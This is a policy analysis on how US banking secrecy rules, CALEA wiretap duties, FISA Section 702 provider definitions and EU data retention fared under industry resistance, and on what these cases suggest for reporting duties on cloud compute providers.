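### The Bank Secrecy Act and the lawsuit against it

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because American banks kept uneven records and some people used foreign accounts to evade US law. The Act lets the Treasury order banks to keep records of customers' transactions and to report some of them. Under Treasury rules of 1972, a bank had to file a "currency transaction report" for any cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it suspected wrongdoing.

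Bank customers, a national bank, a bankers' association and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued (Dybvig, 1975, *Searches and Seizures*). They mainly argued that a bank keeping records on government orders acts as a government agent and so "seizes" its customers' papers. Lu now makes a similar argument about cloud providers. A federal court upheld the record-keeping rules but blocked the reports on domestic cash, according to Justia's case summary.

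In *California Bankers Assn. v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld all the rules by six votes to three. It reasoned that a bank seizes nothing by keeping records of its customers' transactions, because it takes part in them, and that officials still need legal process to see those records. On the cash reports, the Court held that a company cannot claim as much privacy as a person, and that the Treasury had asked for limited and clearly described information. The customers could not contest these reports because none claimed to have made a transaction large enough to be reported. The Court also gave little weight to cost. Bank of America, then the country's largest bank, spent $392,000 on record keeping in 1971 and earned $178 million that year.

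Two justices in the majority warned that extending the reports significantly would raise difficult constitutional questions. But in United States v. Miller (1976), the Court held that depositors have no Fourth Amendment interest in a bank's records of their accounts. Investigators needed only a subpoena to get those records, according to Tax Notes' summary of the opinion. The bankers' lawsuit had delayed the domestic cash reports for nearly two years but had not changed the rules.

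### Bank of Boston

For a decade after the ruling, banks could neglect the reports with little risk of a penalty. The Treasury rarely imposed penalties and relied on ordinary bank examiners, who paid more attention to bad loans. Banks could also exempt customers that regularly took in a lot of cash, such as supermarkets, and few officials checked the lists.

In February 1985, First National Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash transactions with foreign banks. The bank said it had misunderstood a change in the rules. Reporters and congressional investigators then learned that it had also exempted two companies controlled by a prominent organised-crime family.

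The fine was $500,000, or about 0.04% of the unreported cash, so the criminal conviction and the publicity probably frightened other banks more. Dozens came forward to admit similar failures. Crocker National Bank paid $2.25 million later that year, and Bank of America paid $4.75 million in early 1986. Banks filed fewer than a million currency reports in 1984 and several million a year by the end of the decade.

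### Reports based on suspicion, and the safe harbour

A currency report covers only cash, and a customer can avoid one by making several deposits of $9,000. Congress made this practice, known as "structuring", a crime in 1986. In 1992 the Annunzio-Wylie Anti-Money Laundering Act let the Treasury require banks to report suspicious transactions of any kind. The resulting rules took effect in April 1996. A bank must generally file a suspicious-activity report on a transaction involving at least $5,000 if the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the transaction is connected to a crime.

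A bank that reports an innocent customer could face a lawsuit for breach of confidence or defamation. The 1992 law therefore included a safe harbour that protects banks and their staff from liability to customers over such reports. Courts have disagreed about whether this protection covers only reports made in good faith. The law also forbade banks to tell a customer about a report, and it required regulators to consider closing any bank convicted of money laundering.

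The safe harbour protects a bank that reports too much. It gives no protection against the government to a bank that reports too little.

### A quarter of a million comments

Four federal regulators proposed a broader KYC rule on 7 December 1998. They withdrew it 15 weeks later, after receiving what their joint statement, *Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rule* (1999), called an unprecedented number of comments. Most of them went to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The FDIC's *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1999) counted 254,394 comments, 105 of them in favor. The Federal Reserve received just over 17,000, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, just over 16,000, according to its own notice (1999).

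Private citizens sent the great majority of the comments the FDIC received, and most objected to the rule as an invasion of privacy. Political groups organised many of these comments. The Libertarian Party built a website that sent comments to the FDIC, and the party claimed credit for 71% of the total, or about 180,000 letters, according to American Banker's *Privacy Advocates Make Hay From Failed Laundering Rule*. The party wanted to recruit the letter writers, so it had a reason to claim a high figure. The ACLU ran its own campaign and described an alliance of groups from left, right and centre. Representative Ron Paul posted the proposal on his website, and the broadcaster Pat Robertson gave out the FDIC's telephone number on television, according to the Omaha World-Herald (1999).

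Organised letters can still express real opinions. Even if the party's claim is right, some 74,000 comments arrived by other routes, more than 20 times the FDIC's previous record. American Banker's *In Focus Know Your Customer Had Its Fans 72 of Them* implies that record was about 3,000. But *Process is Everything*, an article on the trade site BankersOnline, says many commenters had the facts wrong.

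Banks and their trade associations also opposed the rule, but they did not produce the flood of letters. They told the FDIC that the rule would cost small banks too much, invade customers' privacy, send business to less regulated competitors and exceed the agency's authority. Cloud companies made all four arguments against the 2024 proposal. The bankers also said the rule was redundant because they already knew their customers, an argument few cloud providers could make. They were uneasy allies of the privacy campaigners, and a lawyer for the American Bankers Association accused the ACLU of deliberately inflaming the issue.

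### What came back after September 2001

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with a Senate vote of 98 to 1. Section 326 required the Treasury and the bank regulators to set minimum standards for identifying customers. From October 2003, banks had to obtain each new customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and verify their identity within a reasonable time. Other duties from the abandoned proposal followed more slowly.

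| Duty in the 1998 proposal | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Establish who the customer is | In force from October 2003 |
| Find out where the customer's money comes from | No general duty, but banks must ask some foreign customers with private accounts |
| Work out the customer's normal transactions | Similar duty, to build a risk profile, explicit from May 2018 |
| Watch the account for unusual activity | Explicit from May 2018 |
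| Report suspicious transactions | Already in force since April 1996 |

The opposition in 1999 delayed identity checks by about four and a half years and kept two other duties out of the written rules for 19 years, although examiners expected many banks to carry them out in the meantime. It also kept the question about the source of funds, one of the most intrusive parts of the proposal, from ever becoming a general requirement.

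The September 11 attacks, rather than regulators' persistence, made Congress willing to require banks to check customers' identities. Without the attacks, the requirement might have taken much longer to become law. The Bank of Boston case had a similar effect in the 1980s. Both cases fit Wilson's expectation that such duties pass mainly after a scandal or disaster, but they are not enough to show that the same would happen in another industry.

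### What reporting costs a bank

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, measured banks' compliance costs in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). It studied 11 banks and credit unions of different sizes and warned that the results do not represent the whole industry. Their direct costs in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 at a small credit union to about $21 million at one of the two largest banks. These figures cover staff, software and outside contractors, but not office space or fines.

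| Task | Range across the 11 banks |
|---|---|
| Checking a customer who opens an account | $5 to $44, average $15 |
| Filing a currency report | $3 to $12, average about $7 |
| Filing a suspicious-activity report, including the investigation | $309 to $17,773 |

The costs differ because a currency report requires only counting, while a suspicious-activity report requires judgement. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 automatic alerts in a year, investigated 60 and reported nine. At $4,088 per report, the bank spent about $37,000 on the whole process, or roughly $5 per alert. Writing and filing the reports made up only about 7% of the sampled banks' spending on suspicious-activity reporting. Most of the money went on looking for suspicious transactions and deciding which ones mattered.

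None of GAO's 11 banks spent more than $44 per new account. For ordinary customers, that supports Commerce's estimate of $39 in the dispute over the 2024 cloud proposal, rather than the far higher bank figures that the cloud industry cited. The comparison isn't exact, because GAO left software and later monitoring out of its figure and many bank customers show their documents in person. Companies cost more than individuals to check. When banks had to start identifying the owners of corporate customers in 2018, one very large bank spent $3.7 million on the change. It opened about 36,000 such accounts that year, so the one-off cost came to about $100 per account.

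Small banks bore a heavier burden relative to their size. Compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and about 0.6% at the three largest. The gap would be much wider if every bank needed a compliance department of the same size. A credit union that opens fewer than 200 accounts a year can run a very simple compliance programme. Neoclouds could expect similar relief only if their duties also varied with the number and riskiness of their customers.

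### What investigators get from the reports

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that runs the system, received 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports and 21.5 million currency reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). About 335,000 institutions and other filers send reports. Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed a little over half of the suspicious-activity reports in calendar 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Other filers include casinos and money transmitters.

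In GAO's survey of six federal law-enforcement agencies, more than 72% of staff said they had used reports from the database in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The tax authority's criminal investigators found at least one report on the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases they opened in 2025. At the FBI, the share ranged from 15.1% in active terrorism investigations to 47.6% in its programme against organised drug crime.

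A match between an investigation and a bank report doesn't show that the report helped. Banks file a currency report for every large cash deposit, so many people who run cash businesses have one, whether or not they are criminals. Only 11.7% of the tax investigators' new cases began with a report. In the rest, reports at most helped to build the case.

The Cato Institute (2026) compares 28.7 million reports with the 5,957 FBI arrests that FinCEN links to them, and calculates a success rate of 0.02%. This figure understates the benefit because it leaves out arrests by other agencies and reports that prove useful years later. Cato argues more convincingly that if investigators mostly consult reports after they have a suspect, they could ask a judge for that suspect's records instead, though they would first need to know which bank to ask.

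Another part of the PATRIOT Act, section 314(a), partly solves that problem without mass reporting. An agency with credible evidence against a suspect can ask FinCEN to send the suspect's name to financial institutions, which search their own records. In the 2025 fiscal year, agencies made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and companies. FinCEN sent them to nearly 14,000 institutions and got 64,259 positive answers, about nine for each name.

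Currency reports are the clearest example of a system that collects too much. In *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), GAO found that law enforcement used only a small portion of them. The $10,000 reporting threshold has not changed since 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO (2024) calculated that this adjustment would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

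### Over-reporting and dropped customers

The economist Előd Takáts explained in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) why heavy fines can make reports less useful. The government fines a bank for missing a transaction that later proves criminal, but not for reporting a harmless one. As fines rise, the bank reports weaker suspicions. In the extreme case it reports everything, and investigators learn no more than if it had reported nothing. Takáts suggested lowering fines and charging banks a small fee for each report.

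American banks face this imbalance. From 2015 to 2018, examiners cited about 23% of the banks they supervised each year for breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties, nearly all of it on TD Bank. One of the largest banks in GAO's sample spent about $500 per suspicious-activity report. At that price, $1.3 billion would pay for 2.6 million reports, more than all the country's banks and credit unions filed in 2025.

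No one knows how many reports are purely defensive. The total number of reports rose by about 12% between 2022 and 2025, but fraud may have grown too. The best indication is that regulators told banks in October 2025 that cash transactions near the $10,000 threshold do not by themselves require a suspicious-activity report, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Publishes FAQs To Reduce Certain Compliance Burdens Associated With SAR Filings*. Regulators probably said this because some banks had been filing on that basis. MeriTalk reported a GAO finding that FinCEN can give banks little feedback because investigators rarely record whether a report was useful.

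A bank can also avoid the risk by refusing the customer. A GAO survey estimated that 80% of banks near the Mexican border, plus or minus 11 percentage points, had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) surveyed banks that served money transmitters, the firms many migrants use to send wages home. Of the 86 banks that replied, 40 had closed at least one transmitter's account between 2014 and 2016. Some of those customers may have been laundering money, but others were probably honest and brought in too little revenue to justify the extra monitoring.

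Many banks thought the secrecy of the reports barred them from explaining these closures, which made the closures harder for customers to challenge. According to National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Clarify What Banks May Tell Customers and Other Third Parties*, the regulators said in September 2026 that a bank may tell a customer it is closing an account over suspicious activity, as long as it does not reveal that a report exists.

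### Relief for banks in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has begun to loosen the system. In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed letting banks concentrate their compliance work on higher-risk customers. National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* explains that examiners would judge separately whether a bank's programme was soundly designed and whether the bank was following it. FinCEN also acknowledged that no bank can detect every illicit payment. Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) points out that the proposal would not change the rules on suspicious-activity and currency reports, so the 1972 threshold would remain. The proposal could still reduce the fear of punishment that encourages over-reporting.

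Other duties shrank or slipped:

- In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all American companies from a new duty to report their owners to a federal register, after lawsuits had delayed it, according to GAO.
- Investment advisers were due to start filing suspicious-activity reports in January 2026. FinCEN postponed this by two years, according to Bolter (2026), in *FinCEN Finalizes 2028 Compliance Date For Adviser AML Programs*.
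- On 6 November 2026 FinCEN withdrew a plan from 2020 to collect identifying details on much smaller cross-border payments, as Keely (2026), in *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*, reports.

These reversals suggest that resistance can do more than delay a duty. From 1970 to 2018 the main duties on banks kept growing despite their objections. But the cross-border plan never took effect, and the ownership register lost most of its coverage within months of its first deadlines. Banks had broadly favoured the register, which promised to reduce their work, so bank opposition cannot explain that loss.

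### How far the comparison with compute holds

Cloud computing is far more concentrated than American banking. Three companies take 61% of worldwide cloud revenue. The United States had more than 13,000 commercial banks in 1970, and the ten largest filers of suspicious-activity reports sent about 45% of the total in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025). An authority could therefore supervise the main cloud providers with a much smaller staff than bank regulators need.

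Banks need a charter and examiners visit them regularly, whereas cloud providers need no licence and no agency inspects how they deal with customers. This difference would slow enforcement, but charters and examiners did not make banks comply in the 1970s. Banks changed their behaviour when prosecutors obtained a conviction, and a government can prosecute a company that has no licence if the law defines the offence clearly. For providers abroad, access to American chips could work somewhat like a charter, because under the November 2026 export rule a data centre that will not answer questions about its customers may not get the chips.

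Banks also have a simple unit to report. A bank can easily tell whether a customer paid in more than $10,000, whereas a cloud provider can only estimate the operations in a training run. The provider's nearest equivalent to the dollar is the chip-hour. A report triggered by the number of chip-hours would resemble a currency report, which takes bank staff about 19 minutes. Judging whether a training run is dangerous would be more like filing a suspicious-activity report, and probably harder. Bank investigators know what structuring looks like and can compare a case with thousands of earlier ones, but cloud providers have almost no confirmed cases of dangerous training to learn from.

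A fixed threshold would also become outdated faster for compute than it has for cash. Inflation took about 51 years to cut the real value of $10,000 by a factor of 7.3. If the price of an operation halved every two years, the cost of reaching a fixed compute threshold would fall by the same factor in under six years. Any law that sets a number of operations or chip-hours needs a date for revising that number, or it will gradually cover ordinary customers, as the currency reports did.

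The 1992 safe harbour is easier to copy, and the Cloud Security Act of 2026 would offer something similar for voluntary reports. The 1992 law went further by combining protection with a duty to report. If large fines backed such a duty, cloud providers might report harmless customers or turn them away. They would probably keep a developer that spends $139 million on a training run, but might well drop a small foreign start-up whose ownership takes hours to check.

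The targeted requests under section 314(a) may suit compute better than mass reporting. An authority that suspected a company of hiding a large training run could ask every major provider how many chips that company had rented. Providers would have to keep records but would not have to decide which customers were suspicious, and Congress could set the legal process for such requests. The requests would miss developers that nobody suspected and could miss shell companies with unfamiliar names, so they would work best alongside checks on who owns the largest customers.

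It would also leave less information in one place for an intruder to steal. FinCEN disclosed in November 2026 that someone had gained access to some of its systems, according to CyberScoop's *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*. Investigators had found no evidence that anyone had breached the database of bank reports, according to a Reuters story cited in Eurasia Review's *Money Moves Faster Than The Warning* (2026). A central register of the largest AI training runs would need at least as much protection as that database.

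The scope of a duty also affects who opposes it. The 1998 proposal covered every bank customer, and a quarter of a million people wrote in. Commerce received 21 comments in 2021 when it asked about identity checks for foreign cloud customers. A KYC duty on every cloud account could provoke opposition from ordinary users, much as the bank rule did, particularly if it covered photo storage and personal websites. A duty limited to customers who rent thousands of chips would affect no household directly. It would probably attract few letters from the public, so most of the submissions officials read would come from providers.

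## Telephone carriers and the duty to enable wiretaps

Banks mostly reported information they already had, but American telephone carriers had to alter their networks. The *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA), which Congress passed in 1994, requires carriers to make their networks easy for police to wiretap. In exchange, carriers got money, a large say over the technical rules and an exemption for most online services. They still spent years disputing what the Act required.

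### What carriers had to build

Police with a court order could once tap a telephone by attaching wires to the line. Digital exchanges, call forwarding and mobile phones made this difficult and sometimes impossible. Federal law had obliged carriers since 1970 to help with wiretaps, but did not settle whether they had to design their networks so that a wiretap would work. Bills to require such designs circulated in Congress from 1992. They gained little support until the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, spent much of his own time lobbying for one, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics and the Law on the Electronic Frontier* (2005).

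Carriers objected to the cost. They also feared that the FBI would gain control over equipment design and delay new services. The Act that passed addressed both concerns in part. It gives carriers four tasks, which TIA, an association of telecommunications equipment makers, describes as general capabilities. When police have a court order or other lawful authority, a carrier must be able to:

1. isolate one customer's communications and deliver them to the police as they happen;
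2. isolate the "call-identifying information", such as the numbers at each end of a call;
3. send both to a place outside the carrier's premises, in a format the police can use;
4. do all this without alerting the customer or exposing other people's communications.

A carrier's employee has to activate each wiretap, so the police cannot switch one on from their own offices.

### What carriers got in return

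Congress authorised $500 million to adapt equipment that carriers had installed by 1 January 1995, and let the attorney general decide which costs to pay. If the government did not pay to adapt a piece of this equipment, it counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded it. Carriers generally had to pay for changes to newer equipment themselves, but only had to make changes that were "reasonably achievable", as the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* puts it.

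The money to reimburse carriers arrived slowly. *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, records deposits of $499.6 million in the fund. About $103 million came in the 1997 fiscal year and the other $397 million in 2000 and 2001, at least five years after the Act. The FBI spent about $450 million of it on reimbursements.

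The Act also let industry write the technical standards. A carrier that followed a standard published by an industry body was treated as complying with the Act, and the police could not require or forbid a particular design. Anyone who thought a standard was inadequate could ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to change it.

CALEA exempted "information services", which include storing and processing data over a network. This description would cover most cloud computing, so the Act does not generally require cloud providers to make their systems capable of being wiretapped.

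Both chambers passed the bill in October 1994 without a recorded vote. That suggests the concessions satisfied enough of the industry, though Freeh's lobbying may have mattered as much. In 1992 the FBI had asked for a much broader law and offered carriers less.

### Disputes over capacity and features

The Act required the FBI to say how many wiretaps carriers should be able to run at once. In 1995 the FBI proposed setting this capacity as a share of telephone lines, up to 1% in the busiest areas. For an exchange with 50,000 lines, that would have meant capacity for 500 simultaneous wiretaps, far more than police had ever used. Carriers and privacy groups protested. In 1998 the FBI issued a notice that replaced the percentages with figures for each county, based largely on past wiretaps. Carriers challenged those too, and in 2002 an appeals court sent part of the notice back to the FBI for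 a fuller explanation.

The dispute over which wiretap features carriers had to provide lasted just as long. Industry bodies published their standard in December 1997. The FBI considered it too weak and asked the FCC to add a "punch list" of nine features. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, thought the standard went too far, particularly because it included the location of mobile phones. The FCC took up the two sides' petitions in April 1998, according to CDT (2009), and in 1999 it ordered carriers to add six of the nine features.

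Carriers and privacy groups then sued together and partly won in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000). The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agency rules, upheld the location requirement but set aside four of the features.

| Feature | What the police would receive |
|---|---|
| Dialled-digit extraction | Numbers the customer presses after a call connects |
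| Party hold, join and drop messages | Who is on a conference call at each moment |
| Subject-initiated dialling and signalling | The customer's use of features such as call forwarding |
| In-band and out-of-band signalling | Signals the network sends, such as a busy tone |

The court held that the FCC had not properly explained why these features counted as call-identifying information, or shown that it had chosen cost-effective methods and protected privacy, as the Act required. The privacy problem was clearest for digits dialled after a call connects. A customer using a calling card dials the real telephone number at that point, so the police have good reason to want the digits. But a customer who rings a bank may enter an account number and PIN the same way, and those are part of the content of the call.

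Like the lawsuit that stopped the survey of Bitcoin miners, the carriers' lawsuit succeeded because an agency had cut corners, but the FCC tried again. In April 2002 it restored all four features with a longer explanation and set a deadline at the end of June. The lawsuit had delayed the features by about nine months from the original deadline of September 2001.

### Extension to the internet

In 2004 the Justice Department asked the FCC to apply CALEA to broadband. CALEA exempted information services, but it also let the FCC treat a company as a carrier if the company's service replaced a substantial part of local telephone service and treating it as a carrier served the public interest. In 2005 the FCC used this clause to cover companies that run their own broadband networks, as well as internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network.

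The challengers were mostly universities, libraries, civil-liberties groups and smaller companies. The opening brief by Dempsey, Morris and Gidari (2006) lists the American Library Association, the technology company Sun Microsystems and COMPTEL, an association of telephone companies that competed with the large incumbents. Universities worried that they would have to rework their campus networks, at an estimated cost of $7 billion. Carriers had a year to comply and, according to RCR Wireless News' *CALEA rules for broadband Internet seem headed back to the FCC*, could not claim reimbursement.

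EFF argued that the government had shown no need for the extension, because courts had issued only eight orders for internet wiretaps in 2005 and 12 in each of the two years before. The official report containing these figures did not indicate that police had trouble carrying out the orders. The report is good evidence that ordinary criminal investigations rarely needed the new capability at the time, but its figures excluded foreign-intelligence wiretaps, and police may not have sought orders they expected to be useless.

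In *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006), the D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC by two votes to one. The majority found the definitions ambiguous and deferred to the FCC's view that broadband had replaced the part of telephone service once used for dial-up internet access. Judge Harry Edwards dissented, writing that the exemption for information services plainly covered broadband and that the FCC would have to ask Congress for a new law. Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, thought the ruling contradicted Congress's intent, according to CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal* (2006).

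Universities lost the case but got much of what they wanted, because the court confirmed that CALEA does not apply to private networks. Edwards's approach would have a better chance today, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. An agency that extended an old statute to cover cloud providers could therefore expect closer scrutiny than the FCC received.

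In 1994 the large incumbents accepted a wiretap duty that came with funding, while the companies and institutions that sued in 2005 were offered none. This is consistent with payment reducing resistance. But the 2005 dispute also involved a broken understanding about the duty's scope, and different organisations led it, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of payment.

### Does a wiretap system help intruders?

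Security experts had a different objection to the extension. They warned that an intruder could take over any means of copying calls built into a network. The Information Technology Association of America published a study of this risk for internet telephony, with contributors including Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, and Whitfield Diffie, a pioneer of modern encryption. Virginia Tech's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) Update* (2006) lists the study. The experts argued that because internet callers often change networks, reliable interception would require access points in many places, and someone would have to secure each one.

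In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece, including the prime minister's, by secretly activating interception software in the network's exchanges. Vodafone had not bought the interception option, so its staff lacked the tools that would normally have shown which phones the software was tapping. The case showed that outsiders could turn such software against a government, but not how often this would happen.

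The Salt Typhoon intrusions, which became public in 2024, were much larger. In October of that year the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had entered the networks of AT&T, Verizon and Lumen and may have had access for months to systems the companies used to answer court-ordered wiretap requests. In November the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency confirmed some of this in a joint statement. They said that the intruders had:

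- stolen customers' call records from several carriers;
- compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mainly in government or politics;
- copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from American law enforcement.

The White House counted nine affected American carriers by the end of 2024. In August 2025 the United States and a dozen allies reported in a technical advisory that the group often used known flaws in routers and other network equipment. The intruders could have used such flaws even without CALEA.

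Officials have not published a full account of how the intruders reached the wiretap information. They also have not said publicly whether the intruders used interception equipment to listen to calls, or whether they learned which suspected Chinese spies the FBI was watching. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, had begun an inquiry, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 before it could report.

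Opponents of CALEA were therefore right that a system for court-ordered surveillance would attract foreign spies, and that carriers might fail to protect its records. But the evidence does not show that the Act's requirements let Salt Typhoon into the networks. Abolishing the requirements also would not have protected the stolen call records, because carriers keep those for their own purposes.

Carriers also resisted a legal duty to improve their security. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA already required them to protect their networks against unlawful access. Carriers' associations asked the FCC to reconsider, and in November 2025 it voted two to one to withdraw the ruling. The majority said the earlier commission had misread CALEA, and pointed to security improvements that carriers had voluntarily agreed to make. A legal duty to secure wiretap systems would have partly addressed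 the security concerns that carriers had long cited as a reason not to build them.

### A data centre and the foreign-intelligence law

The duty closest to cloud computing comes from another statute, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 of that act let the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, approved the general procedures for up to a year at a time. The government then served "directives" on companies and later told them which email addresses or phone numbers to search for.

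Only an "electronic communication service provider" had to obey. In 2022 a company argued that one of its services did not make it such a provider. The government blacked out the company's name and the type of service in the published rulings, but the New York Times reported in 2024 that the case concerned a data centre for cloud computing.

The definition then covered four kinds of company, besides their staff and agents:

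- telecommunications carriers;
- services that give users the ability to send or receive communications;
- services that offer the public computer storage or processing;
- any other "communication service provider" with access to communications in transit or storage.

A cloud provider that rents servers to the public already seems to fit the category for storage or processing. But the government did not rely on that category against the company, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Opinion and Order* (2022). The disputed service may therefore have handled customers' data less directly, as colocation operators do when they sell space and power.

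The government argued that the service gave users the ability to communicate or, alternatively, that the company was another communication service provider with access to their messages. The court examined the disputed service separately from the company's others, reasoning that a company that runs an email system is covered for email but not automatically for everything else it sells. It then contrasted internet access and messaging, which carry communications, with a smartphone, which lets its owner use such services but does not provide them. It concluded that the disputed service did not itself give users the ability to communicate.

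The court also rejected the government's alternative argument and modified the directive. A panel of three appeal judges affirmed the decision in 2023, according to the *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The panel noted that Congress could update the law to fit the modern internet, according to Haska's (2024) case summary. One of the judges, David Sentelle, had written the 2006 opinion that let the FCC extend CALEA to broadband without a new law.

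### How Congress widened the definition

In April 2024, Congress renewed Section 702 for two years and expanded the definition of "electronic communication service provider" to include any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists four exceptions: public accommodations such as hotels, dwellings, community facilities, and food-service establishments.

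These exceptions show how broad the main wording was, since Congress would not have needed to exempt restaurants from a definition limited to data centres. Even with them, the wording could cover the owner of an office building with a router in the basement, who might not know what passed through it.

The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include the largest cloud companies, urged senators to reject the change. It warned that the new definition would greatly expand warrantless surveillance, make American technology companies less competitive and endanger the flow of data between the United States and its allies. The warning about data had a solid basis, since the EU's Court of Justice had struck down the main agreement for transferring personal data to the United States in 2020, partly because of Section 702. Cloud companies rarely have such direct evidence when they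 predict that a rule will hurt their foreign business.

The Justice Department replied that it would apply the new definition only to the type of provider in the court case. The promise addressed the practical concern but did not bind later administrations. A narrower definition would have protected companies more firmly, but naming the service would have revealed what the court had kept secret. The Senate rejected an amendment to remove the new wording by 58 votes to 34, a clear defeat for the industry and its civil-liberties allies.

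### What happened in 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress extended it briefly while members argued over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. The provider definition was a smaller part of the dispute. An amendment that Representative Andy Biggs submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would have ended the 2024 change and limited directives to some providers. The Senate bill S. 3893 combined a narrower definition with a warrant requirement.

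Neither passed, and on 12 June the whole part of the Act that contains Section 702 expired, including the definition. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives stay in force until they run out, so companies that hold them must still comply and are still protected from liability. The court had approved another year of surveillance in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). It is less clear whether the government could serve a new directive on a data-centre operator that had none before June.

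Before the law lapsed, some carriers had indicated that they might stop taking part because of the legal risk, as Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported. That risk was small. Refusing could cost a company $250,000 a day, and the court has 30 days to decide a challenge, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). In 2008 the court had already ordered a company, Yahoo, to comply with a directive under an earlier law that had expired. The warning was more useful to supporters of renewal, who could point to a possible gap in intelligence. In November the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial drop in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

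The expiry is not a victory for the industry's campaign against the definition. The House voted in April to renew Section 702 until 2029, but the Senate declined by 52 votes to 47 to take up the bill. The warrant dispute was a major cause, and Sledge reports that Democratic support collapsed after President Trump chose a political loyalist as temporary head of the intelligence agencies. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, as of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill. Renewing the law unchanged could bring back the broad definition.

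### What carries over to compute

Paying companies to comply would cost far less for compute reports than it did for wiretaps. BIS expected its 2024 reporting rule to take 5,000 hours a year, which would cost $500,000 at $100 an hour. The $500 million Congress set aside for carriers would cover that for a thousand years, or for a hundred if BIS's estimate was ten times too low. Because the cost is so low, offering to cover it would also do less to win cloud providers over, since it would not compensate them for losing customers who dislike being reported. Payment would matter more for identity checks on every account, which hosting companies expect to require rewriting their software.

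Industry-written standards may be more useful. Providers and regulators could disagree about how to count operations, or about when several jobs form one training run, much as carriers and the FBI disagreed about call-identifying information. If the standard included a safe harbour, a provider that met it would know it had done enough. CALEA also let outsiders challenge the industry's standard, which reduced the risk that carriers would write one that required too little of them.

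The drawback is delay. Carriers' final deadline for the disputed features came nearly eight years after CALEA passed. In that time, falling computing prices could bring many more customers above a fixed training threshold than Congress meant to cover. A compute law could avoid the delay by setting a simple default, such as a report based on chip-hours, that applied until the industry agreed on something better.

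The privacy objection is much weaker for reports of compute use, because a wiretap gives the police the conversation, while a count of chip-hours contains none of the customer's data. A law that made providers inspect their customers' work would be closer to a wiretap and require the kind of built-in access that security experts warned about in 2006.

Usage records still need protection, since Salt Typhoon took call records as well as communications. A reporting duty would give intruders a second target because the government would also hold a copy of the records.

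The Section 702 dispute also shows why the definition of a provider matters. If a compute law covered everyone with access to equipment, it would include colocation operators, who cannot tell how many chip-hours their customers use. Covering whoever rents out the chips would place the duty on the company that has those figures.

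## Internet providers and data retention in Europe

In 2006 the European Union required telephone and internet providers to store records of all their customers' communications, without the content, in case the police wanted them later. This revealed less than the wiretaps that American carriers had to make possible, but it affected every customer rather than particular ones. Providers lobbied over the terms, and after the EU's Court of Justice struck down the law in 2014, some of them sued to escape the national versions. The test the judges developed would probably apply in some form to a European law requiring reports on compute use.

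### What the 2006 Directive required

The Data Retention Directive, which EU member states had to write into national law, covered telephone calls, internet access, email and internet telephony. Providers had to record who contacted whom, when and for how long, the type of service and equipment used, and where a mobile phone was at the time. The Directive excluded content, including the web pages a customer visited. Each country set a retention period between six months and two years, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes, and decided which authorities could see the records. Before the Directive, providers generally had to erase or anonymise such data once they no longer needed it for transmission or billing.

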